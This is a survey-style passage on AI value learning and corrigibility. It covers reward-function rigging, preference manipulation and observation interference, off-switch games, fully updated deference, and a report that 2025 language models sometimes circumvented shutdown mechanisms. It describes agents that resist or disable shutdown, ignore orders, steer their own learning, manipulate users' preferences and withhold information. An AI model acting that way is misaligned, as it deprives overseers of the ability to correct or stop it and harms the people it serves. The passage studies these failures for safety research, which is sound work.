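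A more cautious designer could use a worst-case rule, which picks the option whose lowest value under any candidate is highest. In the example this is B, with a lowest value of 0.6. The rule protects the person from outcomes that would be terrible under a candidate the agent has underrated, and it needs no probabilities. But it gives a candidate with probability 0.0001% as much weight as any other. It also needs a common zero, not just a common unit. Subtracting 1 from every value of U₂ doesn't change the preferences it represents, but the lowest values become −1 for A, −0.4 for B and 0 for C, so the rule picks C.

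Quantile rules are less extreme because they judge each option by a low percentile of its possible values, which stops very improbable candidates from dominating. With the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an agent that uses the 5th percentile chooses B, while one that uses the 20th percentile ignores U₂ and chooses A. The cut-off determines which possible disasters the agent ignores, and the values still need a common scale.

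### Normalization in a learning agent

An agent that makes a long series of decisions can't simply list every option and measure the spread. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, adapted variance normalization to this setting. Their agent chooses

action in state s = the action a that maximizes Σ_i P_i × (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / √(σ_i² + ε)

P_i is the probability of theory i, and Q_i(s, a) is the total future value under that theory if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. μ_i(s) is the average of Q_i over the actions available in s. σ_i² is the variance of Q_i over actions, averaged across the states the agent visits, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

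The agent learns each Q_i from the actions it actually takes. Standard Q-learning would compute Q_i as if theory i controlled all later actions, which would overestimate the value theory i can expect. The policy and σ_i² also depend on each other, because σ_i² affects the policy and is calculated from the states the agent visits under that policy. The values converged in the experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which they never do.

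They compared this method with Nash voting, which trains a sub-agent for each theory, gives every sub-agent the same budget of votes, and weights those votes by the theory's probability. Both methods controlled agents in small grids based on the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. In one version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. These options were worth −1, −2 and −X under utilitarianism, where X is the number of people on the main track. Under a theory that counts only harm the agent causes, the same options were worth −4, −1 and 0.

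Diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise when the theories are about equally probable and X is large. The variance method often chose it, but Nash voting almost never did, because each sub-agent put its whole budget into its favourite option and the more probable theory won. Nash voting did better in another version, where the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the other theory. Neither theory favours doomsday, but adding it often changed the variance method's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Removing the option would fix this, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't know how to do that in more complicated cases. They also set the theories' probabilities by hand, so the agent never had to learn what anyone wanted.

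### Adding up several people's payoffs

A machine that serves several people and maximizes the sum of their payoffs needs a common scale for the people too. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies such a robot. In its main model, each person's payoffs over all the options add up to 1, which is a normalization rule, though the paper doesn't argue for it. Suppose the options are tea, coffee and water. Someone who likes only tea has payoffs of 1, 0 and 0, while someone who likes tea and coffee equally has 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Getting tea instead of water counts half as much for the second person, just because they also like coffee. The designer could maximize the lowest payoff instead of the sum, but this, like the worst-case rule, needs a common zero.

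People may also try to influence the result. Unlike the person in the original assistance game, each of them cares about their own payoff while the robot maximizes the total. If U₁ and U₂ belong to two people with equal weight, range normalization picks B, but the first person could get A by adding D to the list of options.

People could also give misleading demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem from voting theory to the case where demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later. Any deterministic procedure that gives everyone a best strategy, whatever the others do, must either limit the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person decide. In a simulation, two people each showed the robot one path across a grid, and the robot inferred a single reward function from both paths. The second person did best by taking their favourite path when the two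 had similar preferences, but did better with a misleading path when the first person cared only about something the second did not value at all.

People have less reason to lie if their demonstrations have real consequences. Suppose people repeatedly choose drinks for themselves while the robot watches, and the robot then makes one choice for everyone. If someone's favourite drink is worth 0.5 to them and their second favourite 0.4, they lose at least 0.1 with every false demonstration, while the robot's choice can be worth at most 0.5. Giving more than five false demonstrations is therefore always worse than being honest. This protection weakens if the robot keeps making choices for a long time.

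Even with honest demonstrations, the robot may not learn which option has the highest total payoff, because perfectly reliable choices don't show how strong a preference is. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, for some sets of preferences, a robot that watches perfectly reliable people and then commits to one option loses value in every later round. They also design a procedure that gives people a reason to reveal their full ranking of M options. Its distortion, the worst-case ratio used earlier to assess preference training, grows no faster than √(M log M), but this guarantee depends on each person's payoffs summing to 1.

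## Preventing the agent from steering what it learns

People can have reasons to give a robot misleading evidence about what they want, and the robot can also have a reason to mislead itself. A value learner scores each possible future by the objective it would believe in at the end of that future, so it scores well if it comes to believe in a candidate objective that is easy to satisfy.

Dewey's claim that an agent cannot do this deliberately rests on the axioms of probability. Suppose the agent is about to observe either o or not o. Its expected posterior is

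P(θ | o) × P(o) + P(θ | not o) × P(not o) = P(θ)

because the two terms on the left are the probabilities of "θ and o" and "θ and not o". Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this property "conservation of expected ethics". The agent may expect to learn a lot, but it cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction, because it would already have moved its belief that way.

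Suppose the cleaning robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to its owner wanting the papers on the floor tidied away. If it asks and the owner answers truthfully, its belief goes to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, which averages 0.6. But the robot could also ask, "You want these cleared away, don't you?" If 90% of people say yes to this whatever they want, a yes is no evidence, and the robot's belief should stay at 0.6. But if the designer wrote a P(U | H) that treats any answer as settling the matter, the robot's belief will average 0.9.

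Now suppose tidying is worth 1 if the owner wants it, and leaving the papers is worth 0.5 if the owner wants that. The robot with the faulty rule expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 from the plain question and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 from the leading one, so it asks the leading one. A robot with the right likelihood expects only 0.6 from the leading question, so it asks the plain one.

The faulty rule still gives probabilities that add up to 1 after every history, so its flaw is easy to miss. Dewey's formula uses one distribution to predict what people will say and another to interpret it, and here the two disagree. This could easily happen in practice, because a capable agent keeps improving its predictions while the designer's rule for interpreting answers stays fixed. The conservation argument therefore depends on a single, consistent model whose likelihood accounts for how the agent's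 own actions produced the evidence. It also depends on θ being a fact that those actions do not change.

### Choosing whom to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a goal while they pursue it. They define a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | H) after each complete history H. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history h, the following sum is the same for every policy π:

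Σ_H P(H | h, π) × Σ_R P(R | H) × R

The inner sum is the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities at the end of H. If some policy can change the expected value of this average, the process is riggable.

In the main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is the easier goal and will give the child a reward of 10, while medicine will give a reward of 1. The child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so the child asks the mother.

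Suppose that asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1 under either goal. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. But asking her is worse under both reward functions, since the banker's gives 9 for asking the mother and 10 for asking the father, and the doctor's gives 0 and 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss under every reward function it might learn. Any riggable process can lead to such a loss if the reward functions are suitably relabelled.

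### Learning a fact about the world

A stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable:

P(R | H) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | H)

Here μ is a possible environment, a full description of how the world responds to the agent. The environment determines the probability of each reward function, and the agent can only find out which environment it is in. The child's process meets this condition if the parents are sure to agree but the child doesn't know what they will agree on.

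If each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the learning process is unriggable, because the probability of "banker" is 0.5 whichever parent the child asks. The process is still influenceable, because if the parents would give different answers, the child's choice of whom to ask decides the goal. In that case, no fact about the world makes one goal correct.

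A chess player will toss a coin to decide which colour to play, with the goal that this colour wins. Before the toss, the player can swap the two goals without swapping the colours, so that whoever plays white has the goal that black wins, and vice versa. The goal "white wins" has a probability of 0.5 either way, so the process is unriggable. But the player will choose to swap, because it is much easier to lose a game on purpose than to win one.

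Armstrong had described a similar problem in 2015. His agent doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can produce three of whichever is easy or one of whichever is hard, and will learn which is easy before acting. If it stays unsure of its goal, it produces three of the easy one, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it expects to hear that the right goal is the hard one, asking which goal is right is worth only 1, so it doesn't ask. Each goal has an average probability of 0.5 whether or not the agent asks, so keeping that average fixed doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong therefore requires the expected posterior to stay the same given any fact, such as that cakes are easy. He adds that it isn't clear how to build such an agent and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

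Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: every unriggable process has the same expected reward functions, and therefore the same best behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. An uninfluenceable process can therefore still reward bad behaviour, because the one that matches the chess player's must also make it best to swap goals and lose on purpose. The matching process can also contain strange goals. For the child with two independent parents, one such process includes 1.5 times the banker's reward function minus 0.5 times the doctor's, which neither parent would recommend.

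### Fixing the objective in advance

An assistance game prevents rigging by sampling θ before play begins. If the robot uses the same model to predict the person's behavior and to interpret it, its expected posterior over θ can't depend on its policy. This holds even if the model is wrong. For example, a robot that wrongly believes people answer leading questions honestly has no motive to ask them, but the answers will mislead it if it does.

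The drawback is that the designer has to settle the prior and the likelihood beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, but a developer who expects to find mistakes will want to be able to modify it.

### Learning what people would have said

Counterfactual learning can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent must pursue whatever goal somebody writes on a note an hour from now. The agent can then choose its goal by writing the note itself. If it must instead pursue the goal that somebody would have written had nobody turned the agent on, it learns nothing about that goal from its own note.

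In general, the designer picks a default policy, and the agent uses the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid containing money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, and the father was closer to the agent than the mother was. The default policy was to visit the mother, so the scores below count her answer as correct.

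| What the agent knows beforehand | What the ordinary agent does | Its score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother says banker, the father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 |

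In the second row, the ordinary agent knows what answer it would get, but until it asks, it assigns each goal a probability of 0.5. It therefore values the money at 5, and asking would leave it with only the stethoscope.

The counterfactual agent did well partly because the grid made it easy to work out what the mother would have said. In ordinary life, the agent would have to predict her answer in events that never happened. The designer also has to choose the default policy, and a default of visiting the father would have made his answer the correct one. Someone must also define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can apply to the world, which is the matching problem that Hibbard's agent faced.

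### Paying the agent not to care

Indifference leaves people free to change the goal and compensates the agent for the change. Suppose an agent is maximizing u when people switch it to v. In Armstrong's version, its score becomes

v − E(v | switched) + E(u | not switched)

If the child expects 10 from banking and a parent switches the goal to medicine, worth 1, the expected score is 1 − 1 + 10 = 10, so the child has no reason to avoid the father or seek out the mother. The last term is meaningful because the signal to switch has a tiny chance of failing permanently. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* describes the compensatory reward as the difference between the two expected values, here 9. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) includes this among several related methods, some of which make an agent behave as if a particular event could never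 happen.

An indifferent agent doesn't prepare for its next goal. An agent whose current goal is banking would throw away a stethoscope to gain a penny, even if it knew it would be a doctor tomorrow. It also has no reason to ask what its goal should be, and it might let the machinery for changing its goal fall into disrepair. The designer can add a reward for learning, but that reward upsets the balance that removed the agent's motive to steer. Armstrong argues that the designer could at least calculate the size of this effect.

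### People whose preferences change

So far, we have assumed that what the person wants is fixed, but an agent's actions can change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) lets θ change at every step, partly in response to what the agent does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's rewards, each judged by what he wants at the time, it will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

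The system may know exactly what Bob wants at every step, so better evidence wouldn't help. The designer has to decide which of Bob's preferences count. Using his initial ones makes the objective a fixed fact and protects him here. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he loses interest. Fixing the objective also doesn't stop the system from changing people. Another character, Derek, has always wanted to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

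Using the person's final preferences leaves the system free to change them. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF for language models resembles this, because raters judge an output after reading it, so training can reward a model for persuading them. A third choice, close to counterfactual learning, is to use the preferences the person would have had without the system. This still makes Derek a poet, and it gives up on helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

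The most cautious of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare accepts a policy only if every preference the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. They conclude that all eight objectives either risk harmful influence or are too cautious to be practical. They also point out that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same rewards. If Bob were a reluctant pupil and the system a tutor who taught him to enjoy mathematics, most people would probably approve. Because the rewards are the same in both cases, the designer has to distinguish between them.

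### Limiting what the person sees

An agent may also have a reason to control what a person observes, even if both want the same thing and the person's preferences never change. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study assistance games in which neither player sees everything in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024). An action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effects and reward but leave the person better informed.

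An assistant that shares a person's objective often has reason to be open with them. Suppose the assistant installs some software, with a 50% chance of success, and the person can then run an experiment worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. If the assistant turns on logging, the person can see whether the installation worked and runs the experiment only if it did, for an expected value of 0.5. Without a log, the person's best choice is not to run it, which is worth 0. The assistant therefore turns on logging, unlike the earlier agent, which gained by discarding error messages.

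But if the assistant knows which versions of a program are incompatible with the person's computer and has no way to say so, its best policy is to hide those versions from the list. A person who knows about this policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. If communication took no effort and was always understood, the assistant could show the whole list and explain it. Emmons and colleagues doubt that real communication always meets both conditions.

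An assistant can also interfere to learn θ. Suppose a person has a strong preference about the type of machine that runs her jobs and a weak one about the brand. Both available machines are the same type, so her choice reveals only which brand she likes. The assistant can make one of them look like the other type, watch what she picks, and use what it learns to schedule her later jobs. It doesn't need to do this if she can tell it her preference.

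The third reason comes from the human model. A person has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual explains which setting is better and by how much, while a summary leaves out the size of the difference. With the summary, a Boltzmann-rational person at β = 1 compares 4 with 0 and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, they get only 3.86, because they often choose wrongly when they know the difference is only 1. The assistant therefore shows the summary. The formula has no term for confusion and the example had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether the summary would help someone who finds manuals confusing. A designer who assumes Boltzmann rationality may give the assistant a reason to withhold information that real people would use well.

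### Does the expected posterior depend on the policy?

A designer can check for rigging by simulating different policies, such as asking a plain question, asking a leading one, asking a different person, or not asking at all. For each policy, the designer generates histories from the agent's predictions, applies the rule P(θ | H) at the end of each history, and averages the results. The averages should match, apart from sampling error. For the cleaning robot with the faulty rule, they are 0.6 for the plain question and 0.9 for the leading one. For the child, the probability of banking is 1 after asking the mother and 0 after asking the father. The histories must come from the agent's predictions because a simulator built on the designer's rule would generate honest answers even to leading questions.

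The chess player passes this check because the average is 0.5 whether or not it swaps the goals. The designer can catch it by telling the agent some fact in advance and repeating the comparison. If the player knows that the coin will land heads and give it white, the probability of "white wins" is 1 without the swap and 0 with it.

A system that serves Derek's initial ambition passes both versions, because nothing it does changes what he wanted at the start. To detect its effect on him, the designer has to compare his later preferences with those he would have had if the system had done nothing. The assistant that disguises a machine can also pass, because the disguise makes its belief about which type the person prefers more accurate without favouring either answer. The designer would have to check separately whether what the person sees is true.

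## Checking when the agent will accept correction

A person who sees an agent going wrong may want to switch it off. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Uncertainty about θ could remove that reason, since an attempt to switch the agent off is evidence about what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this happens in an assistance game with a single decision.

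### The off-switch game

A machine is considering an action worth U to a person. Only the person knows U. The machine can act immediately without consulting the person, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine and the person receive the same payoff.

Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to the action's value, U, being 2 and probability 0.4 to its being −2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. A rational person allows the action only when U is 2, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the machine waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The decision reveals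 whether U is positive, and information obtained without loss can't make a choice worse on average.

This depends on the person's choice being linked to U. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.2, and the machine would do better to act. Real people fall somewhere in between. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is worth

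0.6 × 2 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 2 × ε = 1.2 − 2ε

which beats 0.4 only while ε is below 0.4. Now suppose the machine has learned enough to put 0.99 on U = 2. Acting is worth 1.96 and waiting is worth 1.98 − 2ε, so the threshold falls to 0.01. In this example the machine waits only if the person is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess is. A Boltzmann-rational person at β = 1 chooses wrongly 12% of the time at these stakes, which is reliable enough for the machine at 0.6 but not at 0.99.

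A confident machine also learns less from the person's attempt to stop it. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to U = 2, assumes people err 5% of the time, and sees the person reach for the switch, its probability for U = 2 falls only to 0.84, so it concludes that the person is probably making a mistake. A second, independent attempt would lower the probability to 0.22, but two attempts by the same person are not really independent.

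Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a machine should always wait. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a machine whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. P(override) is the probability that the person goes against the machine's best guess. A machine that is certain about U has σ² = 0, so it gains nothing by waiting and loses from any override.

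A designer could keep the machine waiting by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In simulations, this strengthened the incentive to wait but reduced the value the machine produced, and the loss was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from.

Waiting also has to be free. At 0.99, waiting for a faultless person gains only 0.02, so the machine will act alone if the interruption loses more than that. Freedman and Gleave (2022) examine the assumptions that feedback is free, the person is rational, and the game happens only once. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, they show that minor changes to these assumptions can produce an agent that is not corrigible, meaning that it resists correction. They add that behaviour close to corrigible might still protect people from the most catastrophic outcomes.

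### Deference that runs out

Yudkowsky objects in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* that a capable machine can find out what people want without letting them switch it off. In the main example, a machine is unsure which of three utility functions is right and has mostly been pursuing U₁. When it sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, it concludes that U₁ is wrong and that U₂ and U₃ are equally likely. It believes the programmers know which one is right.

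Suppose the machine's best compromise between two possible human objectives scores 5 under either one, while people left to themselves would score 6 under whichever is right. Shutting down then beats the compromise. But the machine could score 10 if it knew which objective was right, so it can get nearly 10 by preventing the shutdown and studying people until it knows.

The same option changes the off-switch game. Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to U = 2 and can disable the switch, investigate, and then make the right choice with probability 0.99. That is worth 1.2 − 2 × 0.01 = 1.18, while waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time is worth 1.1, so the machine disables the switch. A machine can therefore stop deferring while it is still uncertain, because it expects to resolve the uncertainty later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted that the person's decision is the only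 source of information in their game, and that a machine with other sources might behave this way.

Uncertainty about θ gives the machine a reason to let people decide only if what they do is evidence about θ. Otherwise, the machine in effect has a fixed goal, like the agent with the sealed box. The designers also can't easily repair a bad prior once the machine is running, because by default it will resist a change to its prior just as it would a change to a fixed goal.

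### A wrong prior or human model

A machine can also stop deferring because its designers made a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a person recommends one of two actions to a machine. The safe action is worth 1 and the risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error gives the machine 2 + 52θ as the value of the risky action, and the machine doesn't account for the possibility of this error.

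A machine with the error calculates an expected payoff of at least 2 from the risky action whatever θ is, so no recommendation can change its choice. There is a 0.05 probability that the machine has the error and θ is 1, in which case the person loses 50. This lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the person's expected payoff is negative whatever they recommend.

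Adding a shutdown command makes no difference, because the faulty machine expects to do worse by obeying it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky path. This is worth 1 with a working machine and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty machine will avoid the places where the command applies if it can. Compensating it for shutting down, as in Armstrong's indifference methods, works if the machine loses something by avoiding those places, but fails if it gains even slightly from doing so, for instance by reusing the button's parts.

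Carey chose these numbers to make the point, so they aren't evidence of how common such errors are. The example does show that the guarantee in the off-switch game holds only if the machine's reward function and prior are right, but a shutdown button is meant for cases in which something has gone wrong. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it even if the rest of the code is faulty. Carey thinks this is feasible but does not design one.

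Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. They prove that if the person is not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on its posterior mean for θ does better than one that always obeys, provided its model is correct. In simulations with ten actions and ten features per action, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best.

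When the robot's model was missing features, the robot obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. When the model had irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the true model and still did better than one that always obeyed.

A robot can ignore a sensible order when its model leaves out a feature the person cares about. Suppose a robot judges routes only by how long they take, and can choose routes of one, two or three minutes. The person orders the two-minute route because the others pass a sleeping baby. A robot that thinks the person likes speed prefers the one-minute route, and a robot that thinks they like delay prefers the three-minute route. The order looks like a mistake under every objective the robot considers, so the robot ignores it.

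Milli and colleagues show that a robot that keeps only the best-fitting θ takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, so an error in β does not affect its behavior. A robot that uses the full posterior may act differently if β changes, because β determines how much weight the evidence gets relative to the prior. The best-fitting robot is also at least as likely to obey the first order it receives as any other robot that acts on an estimate of θ, even though using the full posterior is the better method when the model is right.

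### Replies, and the case of the missing objective

Defenders of assistance games reply to Yudkowsky that a machine loses nothing by acting if it is right about the objective. In the example with U₂ and U₃, the machine that prevents the shutdown gives people 10 instead of 6 by their own standards. This reply is good if the true objective is among the candidates and the likelihood is sound.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain only about the colour, so it has a reason to listen to people until it learns which one they prefer. After that, it can't learn anything useful from their objections to paperclips, because every objective it considers possible involves paperclips.

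The same thing can happen in the off-switch game. Suppose the machine considers only U = 2 and U = −2, but the action is actually worth −50 because it would destroy something that neither candidate accounts for. If the machine assigns probability 0.6 to U = 2, it waits, and the person stops it. If it assigns 0.99 and the person errs 5% of the time, it acts. Uncertainty protects the person even though both candidates are wrong, but only until the machine becomes confident enough to act without waiting.

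A designer can keep the candidate set wide, as the results with extra features support. A wider set is more likely to include the true objective, in which case the robot can still learn it. But the paperclip AI could consider a million colours without considering any goal other than paperclips, so having many candidates doesn't ensure that the true objective is among them. Carey also points out that nobody can compute with every possible world and value function. The designer has to leave some out, and would need to foresee which ones will matter.

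The remaining reply is to watch for evidence that no candidate fits. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey its first ten orders. For each one, it then checked whether a robot acting on the candidate that best fit that order alone would have followed it. Such a robot would follow any order that is best under some candidate, so frequent failures suggest that features are missing. When failures were frequent, Milli and colleagues' robot obeyed all later orders. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and barely worsened them when none were. The check would detect the missing feature in the sleeping baby example if the person gave several orders like that one.

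Carey describes a case that the check misses. A robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the person choose the good one repeatedly, predicts every choice correctly, and passes the check. Left to itself, it performs the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot can ignore shutdown orders permanently while its records show perfect agreement with the person. In a simulation, a designer can at least remove the true objective from the candidates, as Milli and colleagues did by removing features, and see whether the agent still stops when told to.

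Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make a broader claim for their one-round method, suggesting that a robot that treats people's actions as deliberate signals will be more responsive to them whether or not its model of the person is accurate. But a more responsive robot may still be wrong about what the person wants, as Milli and Dragan's results with a pragmatic robot suggest. In the block-stacking game, someone who wants a third shape has no signal for it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave out actions that are very unlikely under every goal, such as putting a block far from the others, and say that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. That would be the right response to a missing objective, but it comes from a separate safeguard, not the one-round method.

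### When the person sees only part of the situation

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has some code that will delete files from a person's computer. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

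| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best pair of policies has the assistant run legacy code without asking and wait only when the code is modern. The person then knows that a request means modern code and allows it only on version 2.0, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under these policies, the assistant bypasses the person on legacy code even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

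Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without losing value if the person knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to wait if it knows everything the person knows. Both results hold even if neither knows the whole situation. Fully updated deference fits the second case, because θ was the person's only private information and the assistant has learned it.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example, the person at first sees only whether the operating system is version 1 or version 2, and the assistant always waits. When the person can also distinguish 1.0 from 1.1, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send messages can also reduce deference if it can't send enough of them to convey everything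 it knows. If it can convey everything, it never needs to bypass the person. In the file-deletion game, one message saying which kind of code it has would let the person make every decision, for a payoff of 2.

These policies have the highest payoff in the table, but Garber and colleagues still worry about them because a payoff function may not capture everything people want. If crashing the computer also destroyed work that the table doesn't count, the person would want to decide every time. They leave open how often such examples arise in practice.

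### Incomplete preferences and absolute priority

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model the game as a person sending preferences to a machine, which learns a utility function from them. They prove that if the person is boundedly rational, the machine can remain under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about that function. A planner that treated a single best-fitting reward model as the truth would not meet this condition. In the worked example, it would be certain that U is 2, so it would act at once unless the person never made mistakes.

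Their second argument concerns people who can't rank two options, like the person deciding whether to emigrate. If a developer makes this person choose anyway, the person may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the person will then look irrational to a machine that assumes people can rank any two options. Such a machine may raise its estimate of ε and stop waiting, or infer that the person is indifferent and treat choosing for them as harmless.

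If developers let people say that they can't compare two options, and the machine can represent this, the machine has a reason to leave the choice to them. Further learning may not remove that reason, since there may be no hidden ranking to discover. This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection, but only for choices the machine recognizes as incomparable. The paperclip AI would still rank every universe with more paperclips above every universe with fewer.

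Benavoli and colleagues' last proposal is to rank actions first by whether they respect the shutdown instruction, and to use the task only to break ties. If the machine's utility were instead a task score plus a bonus of 100 for obeying a shutdown order, it would have a reason to disobey whenever the task was worth more than 100. A larger bonus only raises that threshold, because ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning that enough of a small value always outweighs a large one. The proposed ranking drops this property. The machine must also prefer to shut down when told to and to stay on when told to, or it would have a reason to prevent the order or to provoke it.

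In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, language models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Putting the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, which models are supposed to prioritize, made most of them more likely to resist. These models were not built to maximize expected utility over candidate objectives, so the experiments don't test the theorems about agents that are. But they suggest that stating a priority in words doesn't reliably give a model that priority.

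Absolute priority handles a missing objective better than uncertainty does, because the machine obeys the order whatever it believes about θ. But if any reduction in the chance of disobeying outweighs any amount of useful work, the machine may refuse every task that carries even a slight risk of making it miss an order. The machine also still has to recognize the order, which Carey's robot could not do because it had one label for two actions.
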